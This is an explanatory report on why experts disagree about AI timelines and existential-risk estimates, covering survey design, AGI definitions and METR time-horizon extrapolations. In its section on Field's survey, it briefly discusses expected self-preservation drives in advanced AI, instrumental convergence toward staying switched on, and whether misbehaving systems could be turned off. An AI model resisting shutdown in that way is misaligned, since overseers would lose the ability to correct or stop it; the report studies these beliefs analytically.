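# Why experts disagree about AI timelines and AI risk, and whether structured debate can find the points of disagreement

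## What AI timelines, risk estimates and cruxes are

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, and an AI risk estimate is a probability that AI will cause harm on a vast scale. People who have studied both for years still disagree widely. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI systems doing AI research) before 2029 at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts it above 50%.

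### A timeline is a distribution

Each of those figures is one point on a full timeline, which is a probability distribution. For every year t, it gives F(t), the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year. The median is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, the mode is the most likely year, and an 80% interval runs from the year F(t) reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses a probability curve that Kokotajlo published to show how much a single number leaves out. The curve forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Summarizing this forecast as "four years" would omit the one-in-ten chance that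 it takes more than 25 years.

Two people can even share a median and disagree about almost everything that matters for planning. Suppose that in late 2026 Anna and Ben (both invented) name 2036 as their median for the same milestone:

| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2029 | 2036 | 2046 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

Anna expects steady growth in computing power to produce advanced AI in the 2030s. Ben thinks present methods will either produce it soon or stall, and his probability that it arrives in the next three years is ten times hers. If each were deciding whether to start a safety project that would deliver results in 2030, only Ben would worry much about finishing too late.

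Their medians would also move by different amounts if three years passed without the milestone. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029 and neither has learned anything else, each has to spread the remaining probability over the later years. Anna's median slips to 2037. Ben has 70 percentage points left, so his new median is the year in which his original curve reached 65%, and it jumps to somewhere between 2046 and 2060.

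None of this would show that Ben had forecast badly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI #194* that half of all events come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median, though he accepts that a forecaster should lose some credit when a likely event fails to happen. Forecasts also go out of date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows Kokotajlo's median moving from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 by that August, so a quotation a few months old may no longer reflect his view.

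*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the largest survey of AI researchers produces its forecasts. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts then fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and merge the curves. Both steps call for judgement, so the published year depends partly on the analysts' choices.

### What is supposed to arrive, and what could go wrong

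Most timelines refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. A system that could do the jobs of an accountant, a translator and a software engineer would be a candidate, but even a very strong chess program would not. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. They say people now often use it as shorthand for various highly capable systems.

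A proposal from Google DeepMind is to test a system on ten cognitive faculties and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly everyone. Forecasters rarely say which of these very different standards they have in mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at a well-educated adult and gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, a score of 57%. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, so they consider AGI to have already arrived. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes them as four San Diego faculty members from the humanities, social sciences and data science.

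Agreeing on a definition removes only part of the gap. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, all forecast when AI could automate 99% of the remote jobs that existed at the time, and their medians were 4, 40 and 13 years. Precise definitions also have drawbacks. When a reader objected that Ord's own milestone, AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, was too vague to check, Ord replied that the remote-jobs test makes forecasters guess about the last 1% of jobs, which employers may keep for humans for legal or personal reasons. Those jobs have little to do with the deadline he cares about. He has a point, but if a milestone is vague, two forecasters can also disagree afterwards about whether it was reached.

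Risk estimates have the same problem. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would count, but a war that killed a tenth of the world's people would not if civilisation recovered. A person's probability of such a catastrophe is informally called "p(doom)", but people use the term for different events. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) gives two estimates from people at the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests its alignment work, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance of things going very, very badly at 10 to 25%. These estimates measure different things, since Hubinger's covers only extinction within a decade, while Amodei's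 has no stated deadline and could include disasters that people survive. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which an OpenAI employee complains that some people use such talk as a euphemism for extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence.

### Base rates, conditional forecasts and cruxes

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. If three of the last thirty new technologies had changed daily life within ten years, a forecaster might start at 10% for the next one and adjust from there. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, begins his case for scepticism with base rates, arguing that extraordinary events are rare and that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. It is difficult to choose which events count as similar. Someone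 who looks at the history of electricity starts with a much lower number for rapid change than someone who looks at how fast AI systems have improved since 2019.

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the assumption that another does or does not happen. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expect an AI system able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a forecaster gives this a 60% chance if nobody slows development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A colleague who agrees with both conditional figures but thinks a slowdown 80% likely gets 20%. They disagree only about how likely a slowdown is, which is a political question.

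A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. For example, a researcher might give AGI by 2030 a 5% chance because she believes that AI systems cannot carry out a research project for months without help. If learning that they can would raise her estimate to 40%, then whether they can is a crux for her. Whether next year's models will score better on exams is not a crux for her if she already expects them to. Cruxes differ between people, so an answer that changes her estimate may not change her opponent's.

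### Four questions that people run together

When a capability will arrive, how fast it will spread through the economy, how dangerous it is, and what anyone should do about it are separate questions. In public debate, people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to all of them.

Williams distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate its own development, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence would transform the world shortly after arriving. The third is about how fast the technology spreads, and one can reject it while accepting the other two. The word "capability" also has more than one meaning. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems do far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than the standard benchmark charts imply, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade. If he is right,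 a forecaster who extrapolates from benchmarks and one who observes real work could reach different conclusions and both be accurate about what they measure.

Some researchers now deliberately study these questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey wave that asked the same panel about the arrival of AGI and, separately, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treat the economic effects as a separate subject in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

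People who expect AI soon can think the risk is low, and people who expect it later can think the risk is high. Someone might expect AGI in 2028 and give catastrophe a 1% chance because today's systems mostly behave well and she thinks developers will go on correcting them. Someone else might expect it in 2050 and give 30%, because he sees no method for controlling systems cleverer than their makers and doubts that one will be found in 24 years. Ord is a real example of someone with a longer timeline and serious concern. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and he has spent much of his career on existential risk. Still, timing and risk are not independent. One reader of Ord's essay argues that early arrival is riskier, and an obvious reason to think so is that it leaves less time to prepare. But later arrival could also add risk, because, as Ord points out, people working on AI safety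 may have lost their influence by 2035 if their warnings have come to look false.

People who agree about dates can still disagree about what to do. The same reader gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He accepts that forecasts should span a wide range, and concludes that most people should work on the short-timeline cases, where he expects effort to make more difference. Ord thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting books, new research fields and other projects that take five years or longer to produce results.

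### Who counts as an expert

At least five groups speak as experts on these questions, and each study's recruitment rule decides which of them it hears.

Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are the easiest experts to find in large numbers. They know how AI systems work and which problems in their specialty have proved hard to solve. Their work doesn't train them to estimate dates decades ahead or to predict how an economy will respond to AI.

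Safety specialists know the arguments and experiments on how an AI system might escape control, and they have usually thought about catastrophe for much longer than other researchers. But people who find the danger plausible are more likely to enter the field, so a high average risk estimate among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Laboratory leaders and their staff see models before anyone else. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, but the unreleased models pointed to progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so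 outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to future progress. These insiders also have products to sell and investors to persuade, and they disagree with one another despite their access to the facts. A May 2026 newsletter from Mint lists Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who think AGI is a couple of years away, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, among those who think it is much further off.

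Economists study how long earlier technologies took to raise output and what keeps firms from adopting new tools, so they are the natural people to ask about how quickly AI will spread. They mostly have to rely on other people's forecasts of when an AI system will be able to run a laboratory.

Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament about geopolitics, and most of the others earned it in earlier tournaments; research has found that their accuracy on such questions persists over several years. They probably handle base rates well and avoid overconfidence. But their record comes from questions that resolve soon, on subjects with plenty of precedent, and it is uncertain whether the skill carries over to a technology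 without close precedent.

### Two aims of structured debate

Structured debate here means any arrangement in which people who disagree must answer each other under agreed rules. It can help them find the crux of their disagreement, or help an audience decide whom to believe.

Kokotajlo has taken part in both kinds of discussion with the same opponent, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought the two together to look for common ground, and its hosts said they did not want to force agreement or imitate "debate-style media". The Limitless Podcast billed its episode as a clash between Kokotajlo's vision of a fast-approaching intelligence explosion and Narayanan's vision of a powerful but controllable technology that will reshape society slowly. Because both programmes had listeners, each served more than one aim.

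The aims call for different measures of success. A session succeeds for the disputants if it ends with a question that both accept as decisive, even if the question is as obscure as how quickly research effort runs into diminishing returns and every listener has lost interest. For the audience, success means that listeners' beliefs become more accurate. That can happen without either speaker changing their mind, if listeners notice which speaker had no answer to an objection. Even a lively debate can fail to make listeners' beliefs more accurate if the better performer is wrong.

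## What surveys of experts show about the spread

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them when machines will match human workers and how good or bad the consequences may be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026.

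### How AI Impacts runs its survey

For the fourth round, the team emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team removed people it had invited by mistake and analyzed the remaining 1,580 responses.

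The main timing question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it. For timing questions, AI Impacts either gives probabilities and asks for a year for each, or gives years and asks for the probabilities.

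| Answers collected | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date moved 19 years earlier over the four rounds, with 12 of those years coming between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release between those two rounds may have changed many researchers' minds. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023 instead of two. The table can't separate the effect of changed opinions from the effect of surveying different people.

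### The spread behind the median

The dates in the table come from merging everybody's probability curves, and a reader can't tell from a merged curve how much people disagree. Let F_i(t) be respondent i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t. If analysts take a simple average over n respondents, the merged curve is

F(t) = [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

If the merged forecast gives a 50% chance that the machines will have arrived by 2042, every respondent might have answered 50%, or half might be certain they will have arrived by then and half certain they won't have. Grace and colleagues report that the merged forecast in the 2023 round reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The twenty years between those dates reflect both each researcher's own uncertainty and the disagreement between researchers.

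Answers about risk are easier to analyze because each is a single number. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2024 the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%, so answers in the middle half differ by a factor of up to 25. The top quarter of answers ranges from 25% to 100%.

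Those high answers explain why the mean is nearly double the median. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%, the median is 10% and the mean is about 19%. A journalist can make the "average" researcher's estimate sound more or less frightening by choosing which of the two to report.

Experts agree on some questions, so Hanania goes too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of those people still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so many researchers are evidently both hopeful and worried. Researchers are split on speed. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29%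 the current pace and 34% slower.

Small changes to the risk question have had only modest effects on the answers. The 2023 survey used four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction, and everyone who completed the survey answered two of them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. AI Impacts considers it a robust finding that the median researcher gives at least 5%, and this evidence supports that, but neither figure is a precise measurement, since changing the version can double the median.

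### Two similar questions, 56 years apart

The wording of a question affects forecast dates far more. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2024 respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, from 2047 to 2116 (Grace and colleagues).

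These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation as well. For any year t, then,

P(every occupation by t) ≥ P(every task by t)

and the 50% date for occupations should come no later than the 50% date for tasks.

AI Impacts gives each participant a random selection of the questions and asks only some of them the "every task" question, so the two dates seem to come largely from different people. The surveys therefore don't quite show that researchers contradict themselves. Because the questions are assigned at random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, so the half-century gap between the dates must come mainly from the questions themselves.

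AI Impacts has no settled explanation for why respondents gave later dates for automating "every occupation" than for "every task". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents to the 2023 round really expect people to build AI that outdoes them at everything and then leave it unused for generations. He suspected that they had chosen not to think too hard. A more charitable explanation is that "every occupation" makes people picture particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, and look for the one that would take longest to automate, while "every task" makes them think of a general trend in computing. Some may also have considered what employers would accept instead of what machines could do, although both definitions are about feasibility.

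Changing the wording moved the date almost three times as far as eight years of AI progress did. Most respondents probably don't have a worked-out model that would give the same date however the question was worded. The trend is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant and both dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2024. But anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' date for human-level AI should also quote 2098.

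### Who answers, and whom nobody asks

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. Let r be the response rate, p_R the share of respondents who hold some view and p_N the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share in the whole group is

p = r × p_R + (1 − r) × p_N

In 2024, 51% of survey respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. With a response rate of 10%, the respondents who gave this answer make up about 5% of the researchers contacted. The views of the 90% who did not respond are unknown, so the share among all those contacted could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but if 30% of those who did not respond shared the view, the overall share would be 32%, and it would be wrong to say that half of researchers see a risk that large.

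Grace and colleagues looked for this problem in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could compare, but within each group, people who worry about AI may still be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future.

The invitation list probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, according to the 2024 team, because they publish less and less at the six venues. This could make the survey's forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers from these companies and from universities, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth. Some company leaders, such as Amodei and Altman, expect even faster progress and think AGI is only a couple of years away.

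Interviewing insiders directly creates a different bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it says that safety staff are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews therefore show that some insiders hold these views but can't establish how many do.

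### A standing panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The survey for its June 2026 timelines results ran from 20 April to 11 May that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this happens and to forecast the year. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

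The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming arrival before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so reporting it without that condition makes experts' expectations sound earlier than they are. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It passes 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

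LEAP's definition is demanding, but AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence is more demanding in most respects. It includes physical work, doesn't exempt the hardest tenth of tasks, and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. One would therefore expect LEAP's date to be earlier, but it is later than the 2042 given by AI Impacts' respondents. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's definition requires a commercial product and acknowledgment by a majority of panelists, which could take years after the capability exists. The rest may come from who answered, or from the same sensitivity to wording that accounts for the gap between 2042 and 2098.

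A more concrete question, also put to the general public, was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median for the end of the year.

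Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set of these problems soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to take the experts' 25% chance by 2039 seriously, but it doesn't show that 2050 is too late by the same margin, because benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's ability to do useful work.

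Because the institute surveys the same panel each time, it can also tell whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked the panel how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their original answer.

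### Which beliefs go with concern

The results above don't explain why one researcher answers 1% and another 25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines which beliefs accompany high and low concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with.

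Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field found two clusters of belief. People who view AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly. People who view it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, and want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The average ratings differ by profession:

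| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

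The professions differ little on whether AI systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, but widely on whether people could switch such a system off. If that pattern held in a larger sample, whether people could switch the system off would be a better candidate for a crux than whether machines can have goals.

Plenty of respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The data therefore don't support dividing respondents into two opposed camps, as the word "clusters" may suggest.

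Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) For "scalable oversight", which concerns how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard for them to check, the figure was 58%. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such concepts, and Field suggests that communication about AI safety should start by explaining them.

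That advice makes most sense if unfamiliarity causes low concern. But low concern could easily cause unfamiliarity instead, since a researcher who thinks the danger is fanciful has little reason to read about it. In that case a reading list would probably achieve little. Career choice could also produce the pattern, if people who are already worried become safety researchers and then learn the terms at work. Ten such people in a sample of 111 could create a correlation between familiarity and concern even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. Repeating the calculation for academics alone would be a simple way to check this.

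Familiarity with a term is also an imperfect measure of familiarity with the argument behind it. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is the standard example of instrumental convergence. Since 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% of the sample accepted the conclusion while hardly knowing the term. And 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a tool from machine learning itself, so some of the unfamiliarity is to be expected in a field of specialists.

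An experiment could tell these explanations apart, and Field included a small one. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided AGI and existential risk. Random assignment is the right method, but fewer than 30 people can have read each passage on average, and reading a brief passage is a poor substitute for reading a literature. A stronger test would assign several hundred unconcerned researchers to spend a few days reading about either AI safety or another subject, and survey them again months later. If familiarity causes concern, concern should rise more in the group that read about safety.

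### How the choice of catastrophe changes the alarm

MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the study ran three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives averages of 21.5% for AI that acquires dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons development.

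These figures look far worse than the AI Impacts median of 10%, even though that estimate has no deadline. Much of the difference lies in what counts as a catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to privacy or democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an event can meet this definition without coming close to ending civilisation.

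Two other forecasts help show the effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives LEAP's estimates for a smaller disaster, and IDM mentions the result for extinction alone from the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert), 70% (median superforecaster) |
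| MIT study | A catastrophe, as MIT defines it, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |

One person could give an answer from every row without contradicting themselves. An advocate of strict regulation could truthfully say that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not, and an opponent could truthfully say that experts put the chance of extinction at about 3%.

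Experts' risk estimates also depend on the policies they assume. For the MIT figures above, the experts assumed that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks. When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards instead, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%. This comparison is more reliable than one between separate surveys, because the panel, the risks and the definition of catastrophe stayed the same.

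The study may also have raised the numbers by having experts rate severity only for risks in which they had expertise, since people who have spent years on a problem may see it as worse than outsiders do. When all the experts chose three top concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, drew only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth in that exercise but twentieth for severity, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

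A survey that asks what worries people will also give a different impression from one that asks for probabilities. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. A researcher could give that risk a 10% chance and still name something else, such as disinformation, perhaps because it is already doing harm.

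### Definition, wording, sample and belief

Differing definitions of AGI account for much of the range in the dates people quote. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to rely on, but far fewer people would probably have given those answers if AGI had to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to ask the same people, or randomly chosen halves of one group, to date AGI under different definitions.

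AI Impacts comes closest to doing this. It assigns questions at random, so it can show that a change of phrasing moves the forecast by decades within a single pool of researchers. It doesn't separate the effect of the small difference in meaning between "every task" and "every occupation" from the effect of what the words bring to mind. LEAP, Field and the MIT study have no comparable test for their main results.

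LEAP is better at showing how the choice of respondents affects the results. It asks experts, superforecasters and the public identical questions, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters' and the public's forecasts for eight-hour software tasks reflects who answered. Field can compare professions in the same way, but it includes only about ten safety researchers, so the averages are rough. Neither survey can capture the opinions of people who declined to take part, and AI Impacts has the same problem on a larger scale.

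The best evidence of real disagreement is the spread of answers to AI Impacts' risk question. The quartiles were 1% and 25%, even though respondents were recruited in the same way and asked closely similar questions. Haste, or different ideas of what "severe disempowerment" means, may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. AI Impacts could estimate how much by asking the same people again a few weeks later and seeing how far their answers moved. Someone who answers 1% and someone who answers 25% probably disagree about how AI will behave or how well people will control it, but we can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

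## How models and arguments lead from shared evidence to different answers

A date or a percentage alone doesn't show why two forecasters disagree. If both write out their reasoning step by step, their disagreement often comes from a few numbers. Modest differences in those numbers can put their dates years apart or their probabilities orders of magnitude apart.

### From a time horizon to a date

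Many forecasts of early AGI start from METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system six times on every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from the time a person needs. If a task takes a person t hours, a simple curve of this kind is

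P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / H)^b]

When t equals H, the chance of success is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a system with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 16 hours.

When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster starts from 16 hours and asks when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The number of doublings needed is

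log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

At four months per doubling, roughly the recent rate, seven doublings take 28 months and end in September 2028. At seven months, roughly the average since 2019, they take 49 months and end in June 2030. Both forecasters accept METR's data and disagree only about which period better predicts the future rate.

Newer figures fit the faster calculation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 in about 20 months (5.6 doublings), by mid-2028.

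The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so measurement error alone accounts for a difference of more than a year at the faster rate. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long people would take on them.

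### Success rates, messy work and bends in the trend

A horizon at 50% success may be too generous if the aim is to replace a researcher. At 80% success, METR's horizon for the Mythos preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI is about 16 minutes. The table shows how far each starting point is from 2,000 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
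|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours: METR's tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 3.1 hours: METR's tasks, 80% success | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |
| 16 minutes: OpenAI's work, 80% success | 12.9 | 51 months | 90 months |

The longest wait is more than three times the shortest. The last row also assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, which Naam disputes.

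How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. If a laboratory can check results easily, it can run a system several times and keep the attempt that works. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But failures tend to cluster on particular tasks. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the system always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

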